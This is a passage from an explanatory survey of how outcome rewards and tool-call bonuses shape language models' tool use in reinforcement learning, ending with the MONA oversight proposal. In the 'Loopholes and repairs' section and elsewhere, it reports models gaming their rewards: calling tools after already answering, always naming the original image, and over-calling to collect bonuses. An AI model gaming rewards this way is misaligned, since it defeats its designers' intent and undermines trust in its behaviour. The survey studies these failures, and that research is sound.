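The 3-billion-parameter base model gained much less, averaging 30.3% against 27.0% for the standard method at the same size. On Musique, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, it scored 4.9% and the standard method scored 4.7%.

Over the first 100 updates, the 7-billion-parameter base model's answers became shorter as it dropped filler words, and its reward rose only slightly. It began to search more often only after that, and its reward then climbed much faster. *ReSearch* (2025) describes a similar project, which also used no examples of reasoning for the model to copy.

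### Learning to run code

A search engine supplies facts a model may not have. A code interpreter mostly does things the model could attempt in words, such as a long calculation, so the advantage of using one is less obvious.

In *ToRL*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) trained base models from the Qwen2.5-Math series, which Alibaba had specialised for mathematics. They gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. To save time, the software ran at most one program per answer. Over the first 100 updates, the share of answers containing code rose from 40% to 80%, and a growing share of the programs ran without errors. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.3%, about 14 points more than a model trained the same way without code. That is a difference of only about four questions out of 30, but the model with code also scored higher on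 the other four tests.

Li and colleagues also tried an intermediate penalty, deducting 0.5 from the reward for any answer whose code failed, because they had noticed that right answers were more likely to come with code that ran. This did not improve accuracy. They suspect that the penalty encouraged very simple programs, which rarely fail but also solve fewer problems. They tested the penalty only on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and their explanation is a guess.

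Allowing two programs per answer instead of one improved results by about 2 points but lengthened each update from 237 seconds to 288. Without any code, an update took 118 seconds.

Late in training, Li and colleagues' models did things that nobody had rewarded directly. In one example, a program failed, and the model rewrote it and got the right answer. Li and colleagues had made such repairs easier by sending the error message back to the model. In another example, the model solved a problem in words, checked the result with code, found that the two disagreed and corrected itself. Li and colleagues give single examples and do not say how common these habits were. *ReTool* (2025) also reports that its model began to repair its own code during reinforcement learning, but that model had first imitated examples of code use.

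*Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025) argues that using models with existing tool skills makes it hard to see how those skills develop. Its method, ZeroTIR (for "tool-integrated reasoning"), therefore starts from the general-purpose Qwen2.5 base models. The share of answers with code fell at first, then rose, and the 7-billion-parameter model eventually used code in 89% of its answers.

The researchers attribute the dip to poor code early in training. This fits the equation, since code that keeps failing makes C lower than D. The recovery is harder to explain. In the idealised version of training, both success rates on a given question rise along the same curve, so the lower one never overtakes the higher, and a decline in calls never reverses. But a real model can apply what it learns on one question to others. Practice on questions where code already helps may improve the model's code enough to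 make using it worthwhile on other questions.

Letting the models run code during training raised their accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter model that could run code up to 20 times per answer in training averaged 31.0% across seven sets of problems. One trained without code averaged 22.7%, even though it could use code in the test. But in over 90% of the correct answers that included code, the code ran only once.

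Tool use did not emerge in every setting. When the researchers let the 1.5-billion-parameter model run code up to twice per answer, it hardly used code and averaged 10.3%, no better than the 10.6% it reached without code. When they allowed four runs, it used code regularly and averaged 16.3%. The difference could be due to chance, since there is only one result for each setting. Alternatively, a small model may need several tries to get a program working, so that code seldom helps when it has only two.

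### When the calls keep increasing

An outcome reward makes no distinction between a right answer reached with one call and a right answer reached with ten. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, express this as a condition. Calling a tool is worthwhile if

gain in the probability of success × reward for success > λ × extra cost of the call

where λ is how much the training cares about cost. With a pure outcome reward, λ is zero, so even a gain of one in ten thousand makes the call worthwhile. Hu and colleagues' equation has the same implication, though a gain this small would increase tool use very slowly.

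Following the method in *ReTool*, Zeng and colleagues first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to imitate examples of code use, then trained it on mathematics problems with an outcome reward. Its average number of tool calls on AIME problems rose from 2.2 to 6.8, with a maximum of 16 allowed.

To judge how many calls were reasonable, they introduced a measure called *tool@1024*. They sampled up to 1,024 attempts at each problem from the model after imitation training, took the number of calls in the successful attempt that made the most, and averaged these numbers across problems. The measure is meant as a generous upper limit, since a successful attempt may make more calls than it needs. During reinforcement learning, the models consistently exceeded this limit.

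This is good evidence that the outcome reward changed how the models used tools, but weaker evidence that the extra calls were wasted. The earlier model may have failed on difficult problems that need more calls, and tool@1024 can't measure how many calls those problems require. Imitation and reinforcement learning together also raised the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 10.4% to 40.0%.

A second experiment gets closer to measuring waste. Zeng and colleagues continued training the model with a penalty of 0.05 per call on right answers. A right answer with 16 calls still earned 0.2, compared with −1 for a wrong answer, so dropping a call that the model needed would have lowered its reward.

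| Test | Accuracy, outcome reward | Calls | Accuracy, with penalty | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 92.3% | 2.2 | 92.4% | 0.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 4.5 | 35.8% | 2.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 8.6 | 24.2% | 2.5 |

Average accuracy fell by about 1 point while the number of calls fell by two-thirds. Most of the calls were therefore unnecessary for this level of accuracy, at least for a model that had already learned from making them. Nearly all the calls on school arithmetic were unnecessary. The drop on AIME 2024 could mean that some calls on harder problems were useful, but it equals little more than one question out of 30.

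Outcome rewards are not the only cause of over-calling. Qwen3-8B, a newer model that had not been through this training, averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved more than 90% of the time without any tool, but often made no calls on problems it almost never solved alone. Zeng and colleagues conclude that models judge their own knowledge badly. Training with an outcome reward also doesn't always lead to many calls. In their tests on easy arithmetic questions, the ZeroTIR model averaged 0.21 calls per question, compared with 3.09 for the 32-billion-parameter *ReTool* model.

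### A task where one call was enough

Xu and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Use Tools*, found much smaller growth on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 44 from 99, 11, 46 and 48 by calculating (99 − 11) / (48 − 46). The model can call a calculator as it works, but the reward depends only on the final expression.

After imitating examples with calculator calls, the model made slightly less than one call per attempt. Training with an outcome reward raised this to about one, where it stayed, although the software allowed up to ten turns. The share of puzzles solved on the first attempt rose from 35.8% to 56.6%.

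The task probably explains much of the difference from Zeng and colleagues' results. One calculation can check a whole Countdown solution, so a second adds nothing once the first has confirmed the answer. Xu and Wang's training settings also left less room for the number of tool calls to grow. They limited each response to 1,024 *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model writes, while Zeng and colleagues allowed about 8,000. Unlike Zeng and colleagues, they also added a small penalty for drifting from the model that had imitated the examples.

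The examples themselves suggested a single call, since Xu and Wang had added one calculator call to confirm each original solution that was already correct. In the published solution to the puzzle above, the trained model likewise works out the answer in words, writes that it will double-check, and only then calls the calculator, so the call does not help it find the answer.

A model trained with the same algorithm but without a calculator solved 50.6% of puzzles on the first attempt, 6 percentage points less than the model with one. But Xu and Wang also corrected arithmetic errors and replaced wrong solutions when they prepared the calculator examples. Part of the difference may come from these cleaner examples, so it is hard to tell how much the calculator contributed.

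### The examples that come first

Hu and colleagues tested how much the imitation stage matters by varying its examples. They used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that accepts images, with one tool for enlarging part of an image and another for running code. They made three sets of 2,000 examples, each with 500 that used no tool. The other 1,500 examples contained one tool call each in the first set, two or three in the second, and at least four in the third. They trained a copy of the model to imitate each set, then gave every copy the same 32 reinforcement-learning updates with an outcome reward.

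| Calls per tool-using example | Effect of having tools on accuracy, after imitation | Answers with a call, after imitation | Answers with a call, after reinforcement learning | Final accuracy with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3 points | 67.7% | 75.0% | 67.7% |
| 2 or 3 | −14.7 points | 58.5% | 20.8% | 67.7% |
| 4 or more | −20.1 points | 50.6% | 5.4% | 66.2% |

After training with the same reward on the same questions, one model used tools in three-quarters of its answers and another hardly used them, but their accuracy was almost the same. The models that had imitated long chains of calls did much worse with tools than without them (second column), so training reduced their tool use, as the equation predicts.

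More surprisingly, the first model was no more accurate with tools than without them after reinforcement learning (67.67% against 67.66%), yet it still used them in 75% of its answers. An outcome reward neither encourages nor discourages tool calls that don't change accuracy. This is a simpler explanation for some over-calling than the model having an inaccurate estimate of what it can answer without tools.

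Hu and colleagues noticed that the examples with many calls averaged only 161 tokens of reasoning before each call, compared with 623 in the one-call set. They repeated the training on 320 examples from the many-call set, mostly those with the most reasoning before each call. Final accuracy rose from 66.2% to 69.8%, and having tools now raised accuracy by 1.2 points instead of lowering it by 2.7. However, a random selection of similar length and type reached 68.4%, so more than half of the improvement came from something other than the extra reasoning. When the researchers cut the middle out of the reasoning in another selection, accuracy fell by about 2 points, which is more direct evidence that the reasoning matters.

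### What "unprompted" leaves out

A model trained without a tool bonus can still learn about tools from its prompt, from imitation or from the text it read before.

Jin and colleagues explain in their prompt how to request a search and add, "You can search as many times as you want." They deliberately avoided telling the model that it must search. If it wrote something other than a search or an answer, the software inserted a note that the action was wrong and the model should rethink. Li and colleagues go further, asking the model in their prompt to "integrate natural language reasoning with programs". They describe the resulting behaviour as emerging "without explicit instruction". That description is inaccurate for writing code, which the prompt requests, but may be fair for checking and repairing it.

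The models in *ReTool* and in the studies by Zeng, Xu and Wang, and Hu and their colleagues were also trained to imitate examples of tool use. Those in *Search-R1*, *ToRL* and ZeroTIR were not, so they are better evidence for emergence. But even their pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, included code. ZeroTIR's software runs programs that the model writes in the format that web pages about programming often use for Python, and a base model sometimes writes in this format before any reinforcement learning. In *ToRL*, 40% of answers contained code at the start of training, so reinforcement learning could build on tool use that was already common.

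Xu and Wang's results allow a rough test of whether reinforcement learning taught the model new solutions or made existing ones more frequent. After imitation, the model solved 35.8% of the puzzles on the first attempt and 73.7% in at least one of 16 attempts. Training with DAPO, their best algorithm, raised these figures to 66.0% and 76.6%. Most of the improvement therefore came from more reliably producing solutions the model could already find within 16 attempts.

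This is the expected result of the training step, since the algorithm learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. DAPO discards such groups, along with groups in which every attempt succeeds. In Xu and Wang's run, it discarded 60.7% of all groups. They also cite work by Yang Yue and colleagues, who found that models trained with rewards for correct answers often do better than their base models on the first attempt but no better, or even worse, when both get many attempts.

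Still, making a behaviour more frequent can have large effects. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of searching when it should, and a question requires three searches in a row. The model makes all three searches in 0.8% of attempts (0.2³). If training raises the chance of each search to 90%, it makes all three in 73% of attempts. To a user, the trained model would seem to have a new ability, even though it already searched some of the time before training.

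The models probably learned when to call a tool, what to ask for and how to use the result. These skills are useful, and the researchers didn't have to specify them in the reward. But none of these experiments produced anything as unexpected as box surfing in hide-and-seek.

### What companies have published

Researchers at large technology companies have contributed to this work, mainly by training small open models. Staff from Google Cloud worked on *Search-R1*, staff from Huawei on the overuse study and staff from Meta on *PRIOR*. All three teams trained versions of Qwen2.5. Microsoft Research describes its own 14-billion-parameter model in Shang, Liu and colleagues' *rStar2-Agent* (2025). The model learned to solve mathematics problems with Python through reinforcement learning. Shang and colleagues report that it reasons carefully before using code, and uses the results to check and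 refine its intermediate steps.

These papers do not explain how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trained their main commercial models to use tools. Zeng and colleagues tested six commercial models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which newer versions have since replaced. On easy arithmetic questions, the six averaged 0.53 tool calls per question, compared with 1.42 for four open models trained mainly with outcome rewards. But the number of calls doesn't reveal how a company trained its model, because a low number could come from an outcome reward, a penalty for each call, or training examples that seldom used tools.

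## What a bonus for calling tools does to language models

If a model uses a tool badly at first, an outcome reward discourages it from calling the tool, so some developers add a tool bonus, an intermediate reward for making a call. A bonus usually increases the number of calls, but whether it also improves the answers depends on which calls earn it and how long it lasts.

### A reward for every call

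In the simplest design, every call earns a fixed amount, whatever it achieves. Qin, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins*, tested a version with an upper limit. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, to solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter. Each attempt earned

reward = (1 if right, −1 if wrong) + min(1, 0.1n) + 0.1 for correct formatting

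where n is the number of valid tool calls. The bonus stops growing at ten calls.

Without the bonus, the model soon stopped writing code. Its early programs failed because of simple mistakes: missing imports, undefined variables, wrong indentation or no printed result. Training pushed it back towards reasoning in words. With the bonus, it learned to use the interpreter, but then kept adding calls until it ran out of room for the final answer, and its accuracy fell.

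The size of the bonus helps explain this. A right answer earns 2 points more than a wrong one, so a call worth 0.1 raises the expected reward unless it lowers the chance of a right answer by at least 5 percentage points. Qin and colleagues limited the total bonus to discourage pointless calls, and the limit ensures that a right answer with no calls (1 point) beats a wrong answer with ten (0 points). But ten calls that cut the chance of success by 40 percentage points still raise the expected reward, because they add 1 point and reduce the average reward for the answer by only 0.8.

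The failure without a bonus conflicts with the results of *ToRL* and ZeroTIR, whose models came to write more code under an outcome reward alone. Code could already help Qwen2.5-32B before training, when access to the interpreter raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 13.4% to 29.6%. The outcome may depend on whether a model's code improves, as ZeroTIR's apparently did, before training makes code too rare to learn from. Qin and colleagues' comparison covers one model on one kind of task, so it shows only that a bonus is sometimes necessary.

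### A reward only when the answer is right

A gated bonus removes the incentive to call a tool and then fail. The developers of DeepEyes, a model that zooms in on parts of an image, used this reward:

reward = c × (1 + λu)

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, u is 1 if the attempt includes at least one tool call, and λ is the size of the bonus. The reward is zero for a wrong answer, and calls after the first don't increase it.

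A gated bonus still gives the model an incentive to make calls that don't help. In Hu and colleagues' equation, an outcome reward makes tool use grow when C, the success rate of attempts with a tool, is greater than D, the rate for attempts without one. With a gated bonus, tool use grows when (1 + λ)C is greater than D, where λ is the size of the bonus. If λ is 0.1 and the model succeeds 80% of the time without the tool, calls become more common as long as attempts with them succeed more than 72.7% of the time. Even if the tool makes no difference to the success rate, the bonus makes calls more common until every attempt includes one.

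GRPO can magnify a small bonus, because it divides each score by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a model gets an easy question right in all eight attempts and uses a tool in four of them. With an outcome reward, all eight rewards are equal and the model learns nothing. With λ at 0.1, four attempts earn 1.1 and four earn 1. The standard deviation is 0.05, so the attempts with a tool score +1 and the others −1, exactly as if four had been right and four wrong. A bonus of 0.01 would give the same scores. So the bonus works at full strength on questions that the model can answer without help, and has no effect on questions where every attempt fails. (Qin and colleagues left out the division, so their bonus was not magnified in this way.)

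Designers can also add a small bonus to the reward for a right answer for each tool call, up to a limit. Suppose a right answer earns 1, and each call adds 0.005 up to a maximum of 0.15, which is reached at 30 calls. A model that succeeds 80% of the time without tools would then earn more on average by making 30 calls, as long as it still succeeded more than 69.6% of the time. A smaller bonus per call weakens the incentive to make each extra call, but the total bonus can still outweigh a substantial loss of accuracy.

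### Many more calls, hardly any more right answers

Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, tested the DeepEyes bonus on a task where zooming in is only sometimes useful. They started with Mini-o3, a 7-billion-parameter model based on Qwen2.5-VL that had already learned to zoom. They trained it on 1,200 questions about how objects in photographs are arranged in space, such as which of two things a man is facing. The test, 3DSRBench, has 5,250 multiple-choice questions, and the model answered each one eight times.

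| Training | Attempts that zoom, start to end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 20% to 2% | 59.2% |
| Outcome reward, zooming banned | 0% | 58.1% |
| Gated bonus | 20% to 100% | 59.9% |
| Outcome reward and a push for variety | 20% to 3% | 62.9% |
| Outcome reward and a push for variety, zooming banned | 0% | 57.8% |

With the bonus, the model went from using the zoom tool in a fifth of its attempts to using it in all of them, but it was only 0.7 percentage points more accurate than the model that had almost stopped zooming. Kim and colleagues report a single training run for each setting, so a difference this small could be due to chance. The program that read the models' answers also made mistakes. People who checked 128 answers from each setting disagreed with it on 2.3% of those from the outcome-reward model and 6.25% of those from the bonus model.

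The bonus model did worse on another test, CV-Bench-3D, which has 1,200 questions about depth. It scored 74.5%, compared with 76.7% for the outcome-reward model and 77.6% for Mini-o3 before this training. The bonus clearly changed how the model behaved, but these results are poor evidence that it made the model better at the task.

One reason is that the extra zooms covered few new parts of the image. At step 40 of training, Kim and colleagues sampled 50 attempts at each question and measured how much the enlarged regions overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bonus model zoomed about three times as often as the outcome-reward model, but the overlap was almost the same (0.557 against 0.554). In one photograph, the outcome-reward model kept enlarging the man's upper body, although the question also mentioned a baby. The bonus model's written reasoning also grew steadily shorter during training.

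The push for variety in the table is *entropy regularisation*, a term in the training objective that favours less predictable text when the model's output becomes too predictable. It reduced the overlap to 0.494 and gave the highest accuracy, although the model had almost stopped zooming by the end. The gain disappeared when Kim and colleagues banned zooming, so varied text alone doesn't explain it. They describe the tool as "scaffolding", meaning that looking at different parts of the image early in training taught the model something it kept after it stopped zooming. When they applied the term for only the first 60 steps, the model still reached 62.5%. The 62.9% is the model's best score at any point in training, so it may slightly overstate the model's accuracy.

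The same pattern appeared in two other settings. With a different set of 6,000 training questions, the outcome reward again reduced zooming almost to zero, and the bonus raised it to nearly every attempt. The second setting used OpenThinkIMG, a system with several image tools, and training questions about medical scans. Accuracy there was 46.3% with an outcome reward, 47.2% with the bonus and 48.8% with entropy regularisation.

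A more elaborate bonus did not prevent the excess. Kim and colleagues also tried the reward from Pixel Reasoner, another zooming model:

reward = c + α × max(H − r, 0) × u + β × min(N − n, 0)

Here r is the share of attempts at the question that use the tool, and H is a target for that share. An attempt with a wrong answer can also earn the bonus, but the bonus shrinks as tool use becomes more common and disappears at the target. The last term penalizes making more than N calls. Even so, within 20 training steps the model was using the zoom tool in nearly every attempt, and its accuracy again improved only marginally. The formula doesn't discourage tool use above the target as long as the model stays within N calls.

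### Counting helpful and harmful calls

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, developed a way to measure what additional calls achieve. They saved copies of a model throughout its training and tested each copy on the same questions, with and without a zoom tool. A call helps if the model fails the question without the tool and gets it right after calling. It does harm if the model gets the question right without the tool and wrong after calling. The model's answer can also change when the tool is merely available and it makes no call, so the full account has four terms:

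effect of the tool = (gain with a call + gain without one) − (harm with a call + harm without one)

Each term is the product of three numbers. For gain with a call, these are the share of questions the model fails without the tool, how often it calls the tool on those questions, and how often the call leads to a right answer.

A bonus might achieve so little because training can also improve the model's unaided accuracy, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly without the tool and calls the tool on half of all questions. Calling the tool corrects 20% of the answers that would have been wrong and spoils 5% of those that would have been right. The calls add 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 4 percentage points, to accuracy and subtract 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.05, or 1.5 points, for a net gain of 2.5 points. If a bonus doubles the number of calls, the net gain doubles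 to 5 points. But if training also raises unaided accuracy to 80%, the calls add 0.2 × 1 × 0.2 and subtract 0.8 × 1 × 0.05. Both equal 4 points, so the tool no longer improves accuracy.

Ma and colleagues trained two models on 14,745 questions, mostly about high-resolution images. Alibaba had trained Qwen3-VL-8B to use this kind of zoom tool before releasing it, but not the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The main runs used an outcome reward. Most of the improvement also appeared in tests with the tool switched off. By their measure, changes in the tool's effect made up only 30% of the total change for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL. Models trained without the tool reached almost the same unaided accuracy as those trained with it (64.4% against 63.6% for the older model, 67.8% against 68.1% for the newer one). During training, tool calls did less and less harm, but the models became little better at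 using the tool to solve questions they still failed unaided.

Adding a gated bonus of 0.1 made Qwen2.5-VL call the tool much more often, on questions it would have failed as well as ones it could already answer, so helpful and harmful calls both increased. Its calls on the questions it would have failed became only slightly more likely to succeed. The bonus mainly changed how often the model called the tool and did little to improve its choice of when to call it.

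For Qwen3-VL, the bonus made little difference. The numbers of helpful and harmful calls changed in similar ways with an outcome reward, with the bonus, and even when the model trained without the tool. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the model's earlier practice with the tool. That is plausible, but the two models also differ in generation and general ability, so comparing them can't confirm the explanation. Developers who test a bonus on only one model could easily misjudge its effect on another.

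### Fading the bonus out

A bonus is most useful early on, when the model's first clumsy calls would otherwise count against the tool. Qin and colleagues therefore multiplied theirs by a weight that falls during training:

μ = ½ × (cos(πt / 200) + 1)

where t is the training step. The weight is 1 at the start, 0.5 at step 100 and about 0.15 at step 150, and it stays at 0 from step 200 onwards. At step 150, a call is profitable only if it lowers the chance of a right answer by less than about 0.7 percentage points, compared with 5 points at the start. After step 200, the reward again depends only on the answer and its formatting.

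Qin and colleagues combined the fading bonus with *self-imitation*, in which the model also trains on its own earlier successes. The table shows what the bonus added to self-imitation on two years of the AIME. Each length limit is the number of tokens allowed in an attempt.

| Model and length limit | AIME 2024, without and with bonus | AIME 2025, without and with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, 16,000 | 63.8%, 66.3% | 56.9%, 60.1% |
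| Qwen2.5-32B, 32,000 | 66.0%, 71.0% | 60.5%, 61.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, 16,000 | 81.2%, 81.8% | 75.8%, 78.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, 32,000 | 81.8%, 85.6% | 78.2%, 80.5% |

All eight scores improved, by an average of 2.6 points. This is the most consistent benefit from a tool bonus in any of these experiments, but the bonus was not compared with a plain outcome reward. Qin and colleagues used self-imitation throughout. They also discarded attempts in which the model failed to call a tool, which already makes tool use less likely to disappear. They did not test a fading bonus without self-imitation in these comparisons.

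The benefits were less consistent on two tasks in which the model acts through text commands, doing household chores in ALFWorld and buying products in WebShop. The bonus helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model in all four comparisons, by between 0.3 and 11.6 points. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it lowered the success rate in two of the four comparisons, from 87.5% to 83.8% in WebShop and from 90.6% to 85.2% in ALFWorld. The ALFWorld drop may not be real, because all seven ALFWorld figures in the row without the bonus are identical to those for the smaller model trained with a different algorithm, which looks like a copying error. Qin and colleagues recommend trying different combinations for each task.

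Models can keep calling tools often after the bonus has been faded out. Qin and colleagues also trained models on the search questions from *Search-R1*, and these models made more than 14 searches per question, which is a lot for questions that typically require facts from only one or a few articles. The researchers attribute this to the early encouragement. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 40.7% accuracy, against 38.5% for *Search-R1*. With 14 billion parameters, the averages calculated from the seven individual scores are 49.3% and 47.1%, although the paper gives the *Search-R1* average as 49.1%. Self-imitation may account for some of this gain of about 2 points.

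### Teaching the tools before the task

In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026) rewarded tool use and correct answers in separate stages. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B tools for zooming, rotating and flipping images, drawing lines and marking points. For the first 200 updates, they rewarded the model for using the tools correctly, and for the next 200 they rewarded correct answers, with no bonus for tool calls. Both stages also included a reward for formatting.

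In the first stage, a call had to be the right one to earn much. The researchers could check this because they had rotated the documents and generated many of the charts themselves, and their photographs came with boxes marking the relevant objects. The reward was

reward = ½ × (best tool score on any image + tool score on the image named in the answer) + formatting

For a rotation, the tool score is 1 if the image is upright and 0 otherwise. For a vertical line, it falls steadily from 1 in exactly the right place to 0 at a distance of a quarter of the image's width. For a zoom, it is

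2T / (2T + M + 0.1E)

where T is the number of target pixels inside the enlarged region, M is the number of target pixels it misses, and E is the number of extra pixels it includes. A 1,000-pixel region that contains the whole of a 100-pixel target scores 200/290, or 0.69. If extra pixels counted as much as missed ones, it would score only 0.18. Dong and colleagues chose the lower weight because including some background does much less damage than missing the object. It raised the average number of calls on a visual search test from 2.1 to 3.2 and accuracy from 42.9% to 46.3%.

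They compared this approach with several alternatives, including the DeepEyes bonus. The last column is a simple average of the scores on all 11 tests.

| Reward | Rotated documents | Shrunken infographics | Visual search | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 50.2 | 50.9 | 28.4 | 55.9 |
| Answer only | 62.6 | 60.2 | 41.9 | 64.3 |
| Answer and gated bonus | 71.1 | 62.5 | 44.1 | 63.4 |
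| Answer and tool scores together | 58.1 | 55.7 | 41.4 | 62.3 |
| Tool scores first, then answer | 77.3 | 71.0 | 46.5 | 67.8 |

The gated bonus helped on rotated documents, where the model clearly needs a tool, but it lowered the score on 7 of the 11 tests. The bonus was as large as the reward for a right answer (λ = 1), so calling a tool raised the expected reward even if it nearly halved the chance of answering correctly. A smaller bonus might have done less damage.

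Rewarding correct tool use and correct answers together gave the worst average score of any training method in the table. Dong and colleagues found that models often reasoned in words instead of using tools when they had to learn both at once. Rewarding tool use first gave the best average, mostly because of large gains on rotated documents and shrunken infographics. On the other nine tests, its scores differed from those of the answer-only reward by less than 5 points. Some of the advantage could come from longer training, if the single-stage models had only 200 updates. The first stage also used information that the answer-only reward did not, such as the correct location of each object.

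The early rewards for calling tools had a lasting effect. In the second stage, when calls were no longer rewarded, the model that had first practised with the tools still made about three to five calls per question. A model trained only on answers made about one. The gated bonus raised this only modestly, which makes sense because the first call earns the whole bonus.

Dong and colleagues regard this habit as a real reliance on tools in reasoning, not as reward hacking. The gains on rotated documents support this interpretation, but the number of calls does not, because an outcome reward doesn't discourage useless calls that do no harm. Testing the trained model with its tools switched off, as Ma and colleagues did with theirs, would show how much of its accuracy depends on tools. The habit of calling tools can also fade with further training. Mini-o3 had learned to zoom before Kim and colleagues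 trained it, but it almost stopped zooming within 80 steps. The tasks may explain this difference, since Dong and colleagues' second stage still included rotated documents, while Kim and colleagues' questions about photographs seldom required a closer look.

### Loopholes and repairs

Models could earn these rewards in several ways without using the tools sensibly. With the gated bonus, Dong and colleagues' model often gave its answer first and called the tools afterwards. It still earned the bonus, which requires a right answer and at least one call, in either order. Requiring a right answer therefore doesn't ensure that the model uses the tools to reach it. Dong and colleagues' own approach avoided the problem by not rewarding calls once the model was learning to answer questions.

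Another loophole appeared in the first stage, where the model had to turn documents upright and name the correct image. Some documents were already upright, so the model could get full marks by naming the original image without calling a tool. It learned to give that answer every time. Dong and colleagues fixed this by training only on documents they had rotated or flipped. The score on rotated documents rose from 67.1 to 79.4, and the average number of calls fell from 7.0 to 4.3.

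Rewarding only the best tool score on any image creates a different problem, because extra calls can raise the score but never lower it. If each zoom independently has a 30% chance of finding the target, at least one of five will succeed 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). When Dong and colleagues used only this reward, the model made a great many redundant calls. When they used only the score for the image named in the answer, it made few calls and explored little. Averaging the two rewards led to a number of calls in between.

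A reward can also be too strict for a model to learn much from it. In one version, the model earned credit for a line or point only if it was within 10 pixels of the correct place. The model rarely managed this by chance, so the reward was again sparse, this time within a single tool call. It hardly learned to mark points, averaging 0.23 such calls per question. With partial credit for near misses, the average rose to 0.64.

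### Paying only for calls that help

Ma and colleagues conclude that designers should reward tool calls that correct an answer the model would otherwise have got wrong, and discourage calls that make a right answer wrong. They did not test such a reward, but they examined the mistakes it would have to fix. Across three tests, Qwen2.5-VL failed 370 questions without the tool both before and after training, and still failed them after training with the tool available. In that last condition, it called the tool on only 99 of them.

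Two of the researchers examined a random sample of 100 of the 271 questions on which the model didn't call the tool, and judged that it should have done so on 82 of them. A bonus for calling could help with such questions. But on the 99 questions where the model did call the tool, it enlarged the wrong region in 52 cases, enlarged the right region but still answered wrongly in 37, and left the target hard to make out in 10. A model that called more often would probably make many of the same mistakes.

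To reward only helpful calls, designers need to know how the model would have done without the tool. They could have it attempt every training question with and without the tool, and give the bonus only where it fails unaided. In the invented example with 60% unaided accuracy, the bonus would then apply only to the 40% of questions where a call might help. But this requires extra attempts at every question, and a few attempts give only a rough estimate. A model that can answer a question half the time has a 1 in 16 chance of failing four unaided attempts in a row, and would then earn a bonus for calls it may not need. The estimates would also go out of date as the model improved, so designers would have to repeat the attempts throughout training.

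## Which approach gives behaviour that can be foreseen

Designers who reward a step can usually predict that the agent will take it more often. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, a bonus raised zooming from a fifth of attempts to all of them. The effects of outcome rewards are harder to predict, since they increased tool use in some language models and nearly ended it in others. Designers may also want to predict when a behaviour will appear, whether it will survive a change of settings, and what the agent will do in a situation it has never met. Rewarding steps helps with only some of these predictions.

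### Which behaviour will appear

An outcome reward, which *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe (2026)* calls "consequentialist", is the same for any two methods that lead to the same outcome, so a designer can't use it to predict which of the two training will favour. The designer has to guess from what the environment makes easy. Baker and colleagues made such guesses about variants of hide-and-seek and reported the results.

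In one variant, hiders could also eat from five food pellets placed close together near the middle of the room. Each pellet could supply 1 point per step, but only after the preparation phase and while every hider was out of sight. The researchers wanted to see whether food would influence where hiders built their forts. The hiders locked the ramps at the edge of the play area, built a fort around the pellets and ate inside it.

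In the food protection game, the hiders guarded food instead of hiding. Fifty pellets were scattered over a central square with sides two-thirds as long as the room's. Each pellet a seeker collected gave the two seekers 3 points and took 3 from the three hiders. The hiders had seven elongated boxes to work with, and only they could move during the first 100 of the 200 steps. For the last 60 steps, the hiders had to stand still while the seekers kept collecting.

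Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort over as much of the food as possible. Instead, the hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance and quickly fetched a box once the seekers were in place.

With hindsight, trapping the seekers in a corner looks like the obvious solution. A fort around all the food would have to enclose 44% of the floor, with walls adding up to 2⅔ times the length of one side of the room. A corner already has two walls, and two seekers take up little space. The researchers correctly predicted that the hiders would put boxes between the seekers and the food, but they expected the hiders to enclose the food rather than the seekers. The geometric error is small, but it would matter to anyone who had approved of building forts and not of pushing the other players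 around.

Baker and colleagues also expected the main game to end with ramp defence, but the seekers then discovered box surfing. One of these three expectations came true, which is a poor record for people who built the games, although researchers probably write more about their surprises than about their correct forecasts.

### Approving each step in advance

One argument for rewarding steps is that people can restrict the rewards to steps they understand. If the agent gets no reward for a manoeuvre that nobody can follow, it has no reason to learn it. Ordinary intermediate rewards don't guarantee this, because the agent still maximises its total reward and can use an approved step to set up a later reward that nobody meant it to have.

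Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to break this connection. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action a in state s that maximises

r(s, a) + expected later rewards

Under MONA, it learns to maximise

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. Later rewards count for nothing, as if the discount rate were zero. The agent can still learn a long plan, but only because the overseer recognised each step as useful. The overseer must judge the action by how promising it looks, and not by what happened afterwards.

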